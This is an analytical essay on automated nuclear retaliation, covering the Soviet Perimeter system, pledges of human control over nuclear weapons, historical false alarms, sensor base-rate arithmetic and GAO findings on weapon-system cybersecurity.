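The Soviets rehearsed the last step of Perimeter on 13 November 1984. American intelligence tracked two missiles that took off 40 minutes apart, and the test looked unremarkable. Blair later learned that the first was a command missile, which had relayed a launch order to the second, an SS-18 in Kazakhstan. Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985, according to Hoffman's obituary of Yarynich in West Hawaii Today (2012).

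Every nuclear state needs a way to transmit an order after an attack has destroyed its cables and antennas, and much of this machinery exists to do that. Only the sensors, the link test and the handover to the bunker replace part of a leader's judgement.

### Did people keep the last decision?

The people who have described Perimeter disagree about what happened in the bunker.

| Witness | How he was placed to know | What he said about the final step |
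|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin, 1992 | Former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, responsible for their control systems | Sensors set off the command missiles, with "no need for anyone to push a button" |
| Viktor Surikov, 1993 | Missile engineer whose team designed the sensor trigger | The high command rejected the trigger, and nobody built it |
| Bruce Blair, 1993 | American analyst who interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system | A small team carries out "certain mechanical procedures", and the rest is automatic |
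| Valery Yarynich, 2009 | Colonel who had the job of perfecting the system in 1984 | Officers in the bunker can launch, but do not have to |
| Mikhail Timoshenko | Retired colonel writing in a Russian newspaper | The system assesses the situation and decides by itself |

Korobushin and Surikov spoke to the same interviewer, John Hines, nine months apart. Surikov told him that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, had rejected the trigger on Korobushin's advice. If that is true, Korobushin had described to Hines a device that he had helped to block. He may have been boasting, or he may have confused the command missiles, which existed, with a trigger that did not. The published text of his interview is a summary from notes, and it shifts in mid-answer from a system in place "right now" to one that "would have been" triggered. Surikov's account is more believable because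 he was admitting that his own design was rejected. But he worked in industry and might not have heard if the military later revived the idea.

Yarynich's account fits Surikov's. He told Thompson that before 1985 the Soviets had designed several systems that could retaliate without any human involvement, and that the high command rejected all of them. Hoffman also says planners drew up a fully automatic version, which he calls the Dead Hand, but decided against it because it seemed too risky. Of the witnesses who described the bunker, Yarynich was in the best position to know, because he had visited it and worked on the system's communications. But he was also proud of Perimeter and had some reason to make it sound safe.

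Hoffman and Thompson relied heavily on Yarynich, and Hoffman's obituary of Yarynich says that he gave Blair key details in the early 1990s, so the three should not be counted as separate confirmations of what he said. Blair was well qualified to judge such material. The National Security Archive (2019) reports that the Pentagon classified one of his studies of command and control so highly that nobody has been able to find it since. American officials confirmed parts of what the Russians told Blair, but they can hardly have known how much choice a Soviet duty officer had.

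Timoshenko's claim deserves the least weight. *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, a post on the blog Russian Defense Policy, summarises his article and offers only a guess that he had some first-hand experience, noting that the newspaper mentioned none.

The officers probably did have a choice. Reiter's finding that no state has given a computer the power to launch a war holds only if they did. If Korobushin's account is right, the Soviet Union gave a computer that power whenever it switched Perimeter on.

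It is less clear how much the choice mattered. Thompson objected to Yarynich that the officer would surely launch, because he would be a trained soldier with a checklist, alone underground, with every sign that the enemy had just destroyed his country. Yarynich answered that he could not say whether he would have pushed the button himself.

Suppose the officer refuses one time in five. If he has only the checklist to go on, he will refuse as often after a real attack as after a false alarm. False launches then fall by a fifth, but so does the chance of retaliation, from 0.95 in the earlier model to 0.76. To refuse more often after false alarms than after real attacks, he needs evidence the machine does not have. He might feel the ground shake, or reach another command post by radio and learn that nothing has happened.

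### Perimeter since the Cold War

Russian commanders say that Perimeter is still in service. *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) reports that General Sergei Karakayev, the head of the Strategic Rocket Forces, confirmed to a Russian newspaper in 2011 that it existed and remained on combat duty. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, who had run that force's main staff in the mid-1990s, called it "functioning" and "even improved". But Timoshenko wrote that Russia took it off duty in June 1995 to please the Americans, and Thompson told ABC News, in *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, that it was still in place but on lower alert.

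Karakayev was in the best position to know, so his statement is probably enough to establish that the system exists. But he also had a motive to say so, since the claim did Russia no harm and might worry an enemy. In their statements, neither he nor Yesin explained who or what makes the final decision. Ryabikhin, a Russian researcher who served in the Soviet Air Force, writes that official sources give no details of how Perimeter works. He also repeats an unconfirmed report that its central software uses AI. There is little reason to believe that report, because the conditions on the checklist are simple enough for 1980s electronics to handle.

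Yesin also said that by the time Perimeter is working, "we will already have few means remaining", because it can launch only the missiles that survive the first strike. In the same interview he argued that Russia would have to adopt a doctrine of striking first if the United States stationed missiles in Europe. So although he trusted Perimeter to send the order, he did not think it made it safe for Russia to wait.

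Russia has also kept spending on human command. In 2020, President Vladimir Putin announced a new command post that could withstand a nuclear attack (The Moscow Times, *Putin announces nuclear attack proof command post*, 2020).

### What a secret system can show about deterrence

Perimeter cannot have deterred American leaders in the 1980s, because they do not seem to have known about it. George Shultz, secretary of state for most of Ronald Reagan's presidency, told Thompson that he had never heard of it. Neither had Yuli Kvitsinsky, the Soviet Union's chief arms negotiator at the time. The absence of an American attack after 1985 is therefore no evidence either way about whether an automatic threat works. Yarynich thought it "utter stupidity" to build such a deterrent and hide it.

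Hoffman says he has no proof of why the Soviets kept the system secret, but he suspects they feared the Americans would find and target it. If he is right, the only government to build such a system believed that advertising it would expose it to attack.

Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that Perimeter was meant to keep Soviet leaders from firing early, an explanation Horowitz and colleagues also report. Zheleznyakov said its purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists", because revenge would follow whatever happened.

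This testimony, from people close to the programme, is the best evidence for a detonation-triggered system, but other testimony counts against it. Korobushin said that the main aim of Soviet command was to launch as soon as the sensors detected an attack. Missiles in their silos could be ready in 60 seconds, and an order from Moscow took 13 seconds to reach every launch site. Blair (2014) writes that the Soviets adopted launch on warning alongside Perimeter. If Perimeter had relieved the pressure to fire early, they might have relied less on doing so. Neither Yarynich nor Zheleznyakov told Thompson of any occasion when leaders switched Perimeter on and waited.

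The calming effect also depends on whether leaders trust their own system. Surikov told Hines that well-informed Soviet officials did not believe their communications and missiles could survive an attack and respond effectively. A leader who shares that doubt has as much reason to fire early as before the system was built.

Perimeter's safety record is not very informative either. The system has never started a war, but Korobushin and Yarynich both say it is normally off. If, for example, Soviet and Russian leaders have switched it on for a total of 30 days since 1985, its record covers only a month of operation.

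None of these witnesses described an automatic system that fires on warning alone, so Perimeter is not a precedent for the one Lowther and McGiffin propose.

### Human answers to the same problem

American presidents guarded against decapitation by delegating authority to use nuclear weapons to military officers. In the late 1950s Dwight Eisenhower gave senior commanders this authority if an attack left no time or no means to reach him. Blair cites declassified papers in which successive presidents gave senior and mid-ranking generals and admirals authority on similar terms. He wrote in 1993 that these arrangements had lasted until at least the mid-1980s and that he presumed they were still in force. The conditions resembled Perimeter's. Officers had to have lost contact with the national authorities and seen signs of nuclear detonations on American soil.

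Soviet leaders would not predelegate launch authority. Blair describes predelegation as "anathema" in their top-down political culture, and he thinks they automated retaliation out of desperation. On this reading, they turned to machines because they did not trust their own generals, which suggests that highly centralised governments will find automation most attractive.

But if Yarynich is right, the Soviets ended up with a narrow form of predelegation. A few officers could launch, but only after the leadership had switched the system on, sensors had registered explosions and communication links had failed. Used this way, the system restricted human authority to launch. American commanders faced no such technical restriction. Blair wrote in 1993 that the military on both sides held all the codes needed for an all-out attack, so only discipline and procedure prevented one.

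Human orders can also be as crude as a machine's. Declassified notes of a White House meeting in October 1968 describe standing instructions for commanders if the United States was attacked and the president was dead or missing. They were to respond with full nuclear strikes on both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was conventional or an accident. President Lyndon Johnson's advisers thought this dangerous, and he changed the instructions to allow a limited response and to treat the two countries separately. An officer might have refused to carry out the original orders, but that would have meant disobeying the president's written instructions.

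The United States also kept some of its commanders out of reach of an attack by having an aircraft, code-named Looking Glass, in the air at all times between 1961 and 1990. Its crew could send launch orders to the missile silos if the command centres on the ground were destroyed. The United States also had command rockets much like Perimeter's. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* stresses that a person still had to decide to use these rockets, as is true of the E-6B aircraft that relay launch orders today. Thompson writes that the United States had every component of an automatic system, including sensors for nuclear explosions, but never connected them because it feared accidents. The United States told the Soviets all about Looking Glass, so the aircraft could deter them in a way that Perimeter could not deter the United States.

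The Soviets also had flying command posts. A Russian account translated by Russian Defense Policy describes three airliners converted for the top leaders, with no passenger windows so that nuclear flashes would not blind those on board. Each could trail an eight-kilometre antenna to transmit launch orders. Perimeter was one layer in this larger network, so it is harder to say how much Perimeter added.

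Britain relies on the letters of last resort. Each new prime minister writes one for every missile submarine. The navy keeps each letter in a safe on board and destroys it unread when the prime minister leaves office. The reported choices are to retaliate, not to retaliate, to let the commander decide, or to put the submarine under an ally's command. Before opening the letter, the commander must conclude that the British government no longer exists, reportedly in part by checking whether BBC radio is still broadcasting.

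Under the letters, as under the Lowther–McGiffin plan, a leader chooses the response in peacetime without knowing what the attack will look like. But the letters leave more time to check, because a submarine that nobody can find is in no danger of losing its missiles, so its captain can listen for days before acting. He can also notice things that nobody thought to put on a list. The letters solve the problem of decapitation without automating the decision, but only for a country whose weapons can survive without being fired quickly.

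### What governments have promised

Governments have described human control in noticeably different words.

| Who and when | What they committed to | Form |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use | Nuclear Posture Review, which a later administration can replace |
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Human control and involvement in the same actions | Joint paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
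| Britain, 2022 | "Human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times | Defence policy on AI |
| US Congress, 2024 | AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision | Statement of policy in the yearly defence act |
| United States and China, 2024 | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Statement by the two leaders |
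| Russia, 2024 | The president takes the decision to use nuclear weapons | Published nuclear doctrine |

The understanding between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2024 matters most politically because it is the only one between two rivals. It is also among the narrowest. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind that decision, so it would allow software to tell a leader that an attack was under way and recommend a response. Brookings notes in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that it was not a formal agreement. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a former State Department arms-control specialist described it as only a starting point.

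In 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, which urged nuclear-armed states to keep human control over the use of their weapons. More than 110 states voted for it and fewer than ten against. The two largest nuclear powers, the United States and Russia, both voted against, which suggests that they would rather define human control for themselves. A vote against the resolution does not show that a government wants machines to decide, since the United States had already promised that humans would.

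Russia has made no promise about AI like the American or British ones. Under its doctrine, only the president can decide to use nuclear weapons, but a president who switched on a fully automatic system could claim to have made that decision.

Little had changed by the spring of 2026. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, wrote in May that Donald Trump and Xi had touched on AI in October 2025 and that no further talks had followed. It urged Trump to reaffirm human control over nuclear weapons and to have experts from both countries discuss AI in nuclear operations. Also in May, the two leaders agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI in general, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026),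 a Center for American Progress report, treated September as the date for the dialogue. By then New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, had expired.

### Where AI is entering nuclear command

American commanders now talk about AI as part of their ordinary work. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, collected some of their statements in a July 2026 speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. In October 2024 the head of Strategic Command said advanced AI would "improve our deterrence posture" and pointed to closer integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities. In March 2026 his successor called AI and machine learning "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret vast streams of data.

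This strongly suggests that AI and nuclear operations are no longer separate. It does not prove that AI is inside the launch system, because Strategic Command also does much planning and intelligence work, the areas where Scharre and Depp found the Pentagon most active. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) lists intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support as areas AI is already entering.

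Kimball worries about AI's role in planning strikes as well as in deciding to launch them, because software that helps write the president's strike plans in peacetime affects which options the president has in a crisis. Kimball says some advocates want AI to help commanders, and even the president, choose among options during the crisis.

Russia automated part of its warning system long before the present wave of AI. Ryabikhin writes that designers had planned a separate visual channel so that human operators could judge the images from early-warning satellites, but later removed the channel. They argued that the algorithm's writers were highly qualified, whereas operators had less training and their judgement depended on their emotional state. The software now raises the threat level automatically. The operator reports the warning and may argue that it is a mistake, but he no longer has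 to agree before it goes up the chain. This changes the job that Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, when he reported a satellite warning as false.

### Why human control is hard to define and to check

A promise of human control does not specify when the human has to act. Lowther and McGiffin, for example, maintain that their automatic mode leaves authority with the president. On that reading, even a fully automatic launch would comply with the Biden–Xi understanding. Congress's wording is harder to evade because it refers to human actions in carrying out the decision. But it is a statement of policy with no penalty, and a lawyer could still argue that switching the system on was such an action.

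The promises are just as vague about how much a person must understand. The Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that anyone can define meaningful control if leaders depend on AI-produced assessments, or if AI has sped up events so much that they need it to keep up. The 2022 American wording at least covers "informing" the president, but it applies only to "critical" actions and leaves open whether discarding a radar track as noise is one.

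Even a precise promise would be difficult to verify. Inspectors under arms-control treaties could count missiles and warheads, which are large and slow to replace. But a state can change its launch software minutes after an inspection, and has good reason not to show that software to a rival. Watching an exercise would not settle the matter either, because a system that has a person press a button in front of visitors may not need that person after the visitors leave. Investigators have interviewed Perimeter's designer, its communications engineer and a general responsible for missile control, and still cannot be certain whether anyone in the bunker could decide whether to launch.

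A secret automatic system deters nobody, but a government might still cheat on its pledge and build one to steady its own leaders. The Soviet Union built its system in secret, and that motive would be as good today.

Two proposals from 2026 are meant to make the promises more concrete. *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), in Arms Control Today, calls for cooperative agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. One such safeguard might be a limit on which codes a computer can hold. Perimeter could act alone only because the General Staff had sent it part of the code that unlocked the missiles. A government could therefore promise that no computer will ever hold a complete set of codes, and that a person will always have to enter the rest by hand after an attack has begun. That would rule out automatic retaliation however "decision" is defined, and it would give inspectors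 something specific to ask about.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent examinations of whether a country's nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States held one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021. New reviews would have to examine AI in everything that feeds into nuclear decisions. They would also have to question assumptions that older reviews could make, for instance that a system will behave largely as its designers intended and that testing can establish whether it does.

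This kind of review avoids the main obstacle to inspection, because a country's own employees read its code. A government could learn from it that its warning crews have come to depend on a planning tool, or that a person who is supposed to approve an order cannot refuse it. The review would do less to reassure an enemy, who would have to trust the published findings.

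## What the record of false alarms says about an automatic trigger

As far as outsiders know, no automatic system has ever had to judge whether a nuclear attack was real. People have made that judgment many times, and the warnings they rejected show what kind of data an automatic system would have received.

Minor false warnings are routine, because other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off heat like a missile's engines. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), records 3,703 routine conferences between American command posts from January 1979 to June 1980. Officers held another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Four times they called a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders. They had never called the final kind, which brings in the president.

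### A simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet missile attack, with about 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive. The attack was a test scenario. The Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that test software had passed the simulation to the regular display for reasons nobody could explain, and that NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be replicated. This corrects popular accounts, which blame someone for loading the wrong training tape.

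The test data ran for three minutes, and NORAD took eight to become confident that there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that it took less than six minutes, in a report attached to Odom's White House memo *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Officers became suspicious within about a minute, because some command posts received data directly from the sensors. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars had detected no submarine missiles, although the display showed more than 200 on their way.

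By then, fighters were taking off, and so was the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) reports that missile crews were on their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown had better access to the facts, but he also had a reason to reassure the president.

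Soviet officers had made similar mistakes. Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, describes two in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025). In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training programme on the live computer to impress a visiting party official. The programme showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. Officers called it off about seven minutes before the missiles were due to land. In March 1979 a computer treated an American missile path stored for calibration as a real one.

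After the November alarm, NORAD moved its testing to a separate centre that cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

### A faulty chip

The next serious American alarm began in the early hours of 3 June 1980. A display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200 just 18 seconds later. Within about two minutes SAC had sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Brown's memo to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), records that the Pentagon's screens began to show missiles 12 minutes after the first signal, and soon showed 220 as having already landed. The threat assessment conference ended after 32 minutes, about as long as a missile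 takes to fly from Russia.

Hart and Goldwater report that every command post doubted the data within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts were seeing different attacks.

Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip in a device that sent NORAD's messages to the other command posts. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to 2s. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its staff could not see the altered messages.

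Technicians added software to catch the error, but it happened again on 6 June, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time. The explanation has gaps. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that stray 2s do not account for the 9,000 missiles that one display showed for a few seconds on 28 May, or for the six that another showed on 6 June. Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected chip to fail again in tests.

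Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. The General Accounting Office told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgements can be true, because Strategic Air Command's first step was only to start some engines, which it could shut down again. Unlike Strategic Air Command, an automatic retaliation system would launch weapons as its first step.

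### Petrov's alarm and the Norwegian rocket

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet computer reported from satellite data that the United States had launched a missile, and then several more. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) gives the total as five. The alarm went up the chain of command automatically. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, had his crew check the equipment and software, and they found nothing wrong. But the visual picture from the satellite did not confirm a launch, and Petrov reported a false alarm. Ground radars also showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. Petrov later said he was sure only after 23 minutes, when nothing had happened. A commission found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

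Petrov had other reasons for doubt. He thought that a surprise attack was unlikely, even in that tense autumn, and that the Americans would not start a war with so few missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and prone to errors.

Podvig thinks the 1983 false alarm was less dangerous than popular accounts suggest when they credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. He argues that Soviet leaders who believed the alarm would at most have sent a preliminary command, which made it possible to transmit a launch order later. They would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. This conflicts with the testimony of Korobushin and Blair that Soviet commanders meant to launch on warning. Podvig accepts that the system made such a launch technically possible, but he cites Soviet designers and officers who described waiting as the normal procedure. If he is right, the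 Soviet Union had a second safeguard that did not depend on Petrov's judgement.

On 25 January 1995 a Russian radar detected a scientific rocket climbing from the Norwegian coast. It was larger than any launched from that site before. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice had probably not reached the radar crew. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase during the alarm. Podvig doubts this, because no disinterested source confirms it and there is some evidence that officials only demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the day after the launch. It is unclear how long the alarm lasted or what ended it. The rocket was heading towards the North Pole, so its path would have become less worrying as the radar tracked it.

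### Which triggers would have fired

Whether a warning-triggered system would have fired in these cases depends on where it got its data. The table assumes that the system is on and that nobody can stop it.

| False alarm | Trigger reads the processed warning | Trigger needs satellites and radars to report an attack separately | Trigger needs explosions and lost contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Very likely fires | Holds | Holds |
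| 3 June 1980 | Fires if it simply counts missiles | Holds | Holds |
| September 1983 | Fires if five missiles are enough | Holds | Holds |
| January 1995 | Fires only if one missile is enough | Might fire if one missile is enough | Holds |

Software that checked whether an attack looked plausible might have rejected the June 1980 data, which PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes as seemingly random numbers. But the 1979 test had a recognisable attack pattern, so a better model of what an attack looks like would have made that alarm more convincing.

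A built-in delay would also have helped in 1979, when the false data lasted three minutes. It is less clear that a delay would have helped on 3 June 1980, when false missiles kept appearing on one screen or another well after the first alarm.

Detonation triggers do well in the table, but these cases don't test them hard. Leaders stayed in contact throughout, so the requirement that contact be lost was never close to being met. The other requirement, a detected explosion, could be met falsely if engineers relied on the existing warning system. NORAD's main computer handled reports of nuclear explosions as well as missile warnings, and on 3 June 1980 the Pentagon's display wrongly showed missiles that had already landed. A machine that accepted this as proof of an explosion would have been wrong, so it would need its own instruments for detecting explosions.

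Russia may since have moved towards the riskier kind of trigger. Podvig notes that Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine allows nuclear use on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are incoming, though he suspects the wording may be meant to keep enemies uncertain.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose real attacks come once in 1,000 years on average and the system detects 99 per cent of them, but it also raises a convincing false alarm once in ten years. Over 1,000 years there will be about one true alarm and 100 false ones, so about 1 per cent of alarms will be real.

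A second sensor can improve this greatly. If it confirms every real attack that the first one detects, and only one false alarm in 1,000, the chance that a confirmed alarm is real rises to about 91 per cent. But this assumes that the two sensors' errors are independent. If 1 per cent of false alarms have a cause that triggers both sensors, the chance drops to about 47 per cent.

| What has to report an attack | True alarms in 1,000 years | False alarms in 1,000 years | Chance that an alarm is real |
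|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.99 | 100 | 1% |
| Two sensors with independent errors | 0.99 | 0.1 | 91% |
| Two sensors, if 1% of false alarms fool both | 0.99 | 1.1 | 47% |
| Three sensors, if 1% of false alarms fool all three | 0.99 | 1.0 | 50% |

In the earlier calculation, a president with a fragile second strike did better to fire once he was more than 71 per cent sure of an attack. Two sensors would meet that standard if they were fully independent, but not if they shared a small weakness.

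The last row is a problem for Lowther and McGiffin's safeguard, which requires several algorithms of different design to agree. Adding algorithms removes more of the independent errors, but none of the errors that fool every algorithm. With these figures, even if a thousand algorithms agreed that an attack was under way, they would be wrong half the time. To make an alarm 99 per cent likely to be real, the owner would have to reduce the share of false alarms that fool everything from one in 100 to about one in 10,000.

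History suggests that shared causes of error are common. The eight cases here include the two lesser alarms that led to American threat assessment conferences. In four of the eight, the false data came from a computer or communication device rather than a sensor: the Soviet training exercise, the Soviet calibration error, the NORAD test and the faulty chip. Algorithms that all read the processed data would have received the same false report of an attack.

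In two more cases, the Norwegian rocket and a Soviet exercise in March 1980, the sensors had detected real launches. In the Soviet exercise, a submarine fired four missiles near the Kuril Islands, and one seemed at first to be heading for the United States. A real missile gives off heat and reflects radar, so a second sensor would confirm it even if the warning was wrong about where it was going or why.

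Only the other two cases were misreadings that a different kind of sensor could be expected to expose: Petrov's alarm, and one in October 1979, when a radar mistook a falling piece of an old rocket for a missile. Eight well-known cases cannot give a reliable rate, but they suggest that 1 per cent is optimistic for algorithms that share a data feed. The algorithms would be much safer if each had a separate connection to a different sensor.

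### How likely an attack seemed beforehand

The same alarm is more believable in a crisis. If the yearly chance of attack is 5 per cent, as in the earlier example of a severe crisis, an alarm from the two sensors with a shared weakness will be right about 98 per cent of the time. This is another argument for switching an automatic system on only in a crisis. But crises also bring exercises, missile tests and military movements, which can cause false alarms. If false alarms become ten times as common, the figure falls to about 82 per cent.

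Petrov reasoned this way when he judged a surprise attack unlikely. Engineers could build a similar starting estimate into a machine, but someone would have to choose it and keep it up to date.

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began an operation to find out whether the West was preparing a nuclear missile attack. It was called RYAN or VRYAN, from the Russian for such an attack. *WarGames for real* (2021), a blog post, describes a KGB computer model meant to forecast an attack from data on NATO activities. According to the post, Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983, triggered a forecast of an attack. The post is weak evidence for what the model calculated, though it draws on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain.

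Gordievsky also described a problem with the model's inputs. Moscow had told KGB officers in the West to look for alarming signs, so they reported signs that they did not believe. The reports therefore partly reflected what Moscow already feared. Collecting more of them would not have helped, because officers following the same instructions were not independent sources.

A forecast like this could not set off either kind of automatic system, because it involves no missiles or explosions. But a government might use it to decide when to switch to automatic mode. In November 1983, such a government could have switched the system on in response to an exercise.

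### What AI could improve

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites Cox and Williams (2021) among those who think AI and autonomous systems could be stabilising, because better early warning could give leaders more time to consider a response.

The historical cases partly support this. Better image analysis might have recognised the lighting that caused the satellite software's false alarm in 1983. Software could have matched the falling rocket part against a catalogue of objects in orbit. In 1995 a program that read launch notices could have linked Norway's announcement to the radar track, which is an easy task for current AI. A government can have these benefits without letting the software launch anything.

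AI would have helped less with the 1979 test, because the test was designed to look like an attack. Fixing the problem caused by the faulty chip did not require AI, since NORAD stopped using attack-warning messages to test its lines and added ordinary checks that each message went out as written.

The kind of error AI removes matters more than how many errors it removes. If AI made every kind of false alarm ten times rarer, the 47 per cent in the table would rise to about 90 per cent. If it removed only single-sensor errors and left those shared between sensors, the figure would rise to about 50 per cent.

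The software would also have to be very consistent. The 147 possible threats that Hart and Goldwater counted in 18 months come to about 98 a year. If software judged all of them and its owner would tolerate one false launch in 1,000 years, it could make only one mistake in about 98,000 judgements. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need nearly 300,000 correct judgements in a row, which would take about 3,000 years at 98 a year.

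Testers could run that many simulations in a short time. AI models have become far more capable since 2019, and one might well pass. But without a real attack to check the result against, it would apply only to situations that the simulation could produce, and few people would have thought of simulating a chip that turned zeros into 2s. Horowitz and colleagues note that automation often lacks people's flexibility in responding to events in their wider context. Agahi similarly argues that AI used for early warning may be good at detecting a launch but may lack the political and military knowledge needed to decide whether it is a threat.

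### Two common comparisons

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists compared the 2010 "flash crash" in share prices to a clash between two AI command systems. A five-second automatic pause in one futures market helped to stop the fall, and exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. Nobody can cancel a missile strike after it has happened, so the comparison understates the danger in this respect. But the crash involved many competing programs, which makes it a poor model for a single system acting on false sensor readings.

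The Boeing 737 MAX is a closer parallel. Two crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down because of a false reading from one sensor. Each aircraft had a second sensor, but the software did not compare the two. Nuclear warning systems have checked satellites against radars for decades, so the parallel applies only to a trigger that omits this check. After the crashes, investigators found the cause and Boeing changed the software, and Horowitz and colleagues credit automation with making airliners safer overall. The designers of an automatic retaliation system would have no record of ordinary use to learn from, and the system's first failure could start a nuclear war.

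### What the human record leaves out

People caught all of the known false alarms. If they had believed one and launched, there might be no historians to record it, so the record may overstate how reliable human judgement is. If officers and leaders had a one in ten chance of wrongly launching in each of the eight cases, they would still have had about a 43 per cent chance of getting through all eight without a launch.

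People also made many mistakes before reaching the right answer. On 3 June 1980 every command post thought the data was false, but an officer still called a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater say this was to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The conference also caused the Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off. Podvig finds the decision to call it hard to explain, and thinks the operators gave too much weight to a screen that the sensors contradicted. He suspects that an impressive AI-generated assessment would be even harder to dismiss, a problem known as automation bias.

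But people can also change their procedures after a mistake. SAC's duty officer used to send the crews to their aircraft at any sign of attack. A NORAD talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, records a new rule that he should wait until NORAD expressed some confidence in the warning or the sensors confirmed it directly. Hart and Goldwater also recommended keeping the people who decide whether the country is under attack separate from those who respond, two jobs that an automatic retaliation system would combine.

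Officers can be good at recognising an order that makes no sense. In the mid-1970s a fault sent about 30 Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that only one obeyed, and the rest realised it was a mistake.

An advocate of automation could worry that the same officers might have ignored a real order. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether American crews would have coped with a real attack if false data had come first. Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms "cause a real alarm to be ignored". Nobody knows how often people would ignore a real alarm, because no nuclear-armed state has suffered a nuclear attack.

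## What security tests and incidents show about military systems

In the earlier model, automatic retaliation stopped deterring the frightened state once that state believed it had more than about a 38 per cent chance of disabling the system. No government has published an estimate of that chance for a real nuclear system. The closest public evidence comes from security tests of other American weapons, the little that officials disclose about nuclear command, and a few break-ins and breakdowns. Most of this evidence is American because other nuclear-armed states publish far less about their failures.

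### Tests of weapons under development

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) draws on security tests the Pentagon ran between 2012 and 2017. Nearly every major weapon programme that went through operational testing in those years had flaws that could have stopped the weapon from doing its job. In one test, two people got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Another worked inside a system for several weeks without anyone noticing. When testers made one system restart, its operators did not suspect an attack because it often crashed on its own.

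The unnoticed intrusions are the most worrying of these results for automatic retaliation, because an owner who doesn't know about an intrusion will leave the system on.

Known flaws also went unfixed. One programme had corrected only one of the 20 flaws found in an earlier test, and the testers used the same flaws to take control again. Staff on another programme said they were supposed to install security fixes within 21 days, but that fully testing a fix could take months. They had good reason to delay, because a faulty update to a missile could be disastrous.

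It is hard to tell how far these results apply to nuclear command. GAO kept the systems' names secret, so readers cannot tell whether any were nuclear. All were still under development, and their makers may have fixed the flaws before the weapons entered service. Some systems also did better than others. One kept out remote attackers, but not people with physical access.

But the tests were also easier to withstand than a real attack in some ways. Most lasted days or weeks, and one team had only 41 hours, whereas a determined enemy could take years. The testers mostly used basic or moderately advanced techniques. Some programme officials complained that the testers had received design information an enemy would not have. The test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that this made up for the limits on time and money. They have the better argument where the attacker is Russia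 or China, since either could spend years spying to learn how an important system works.

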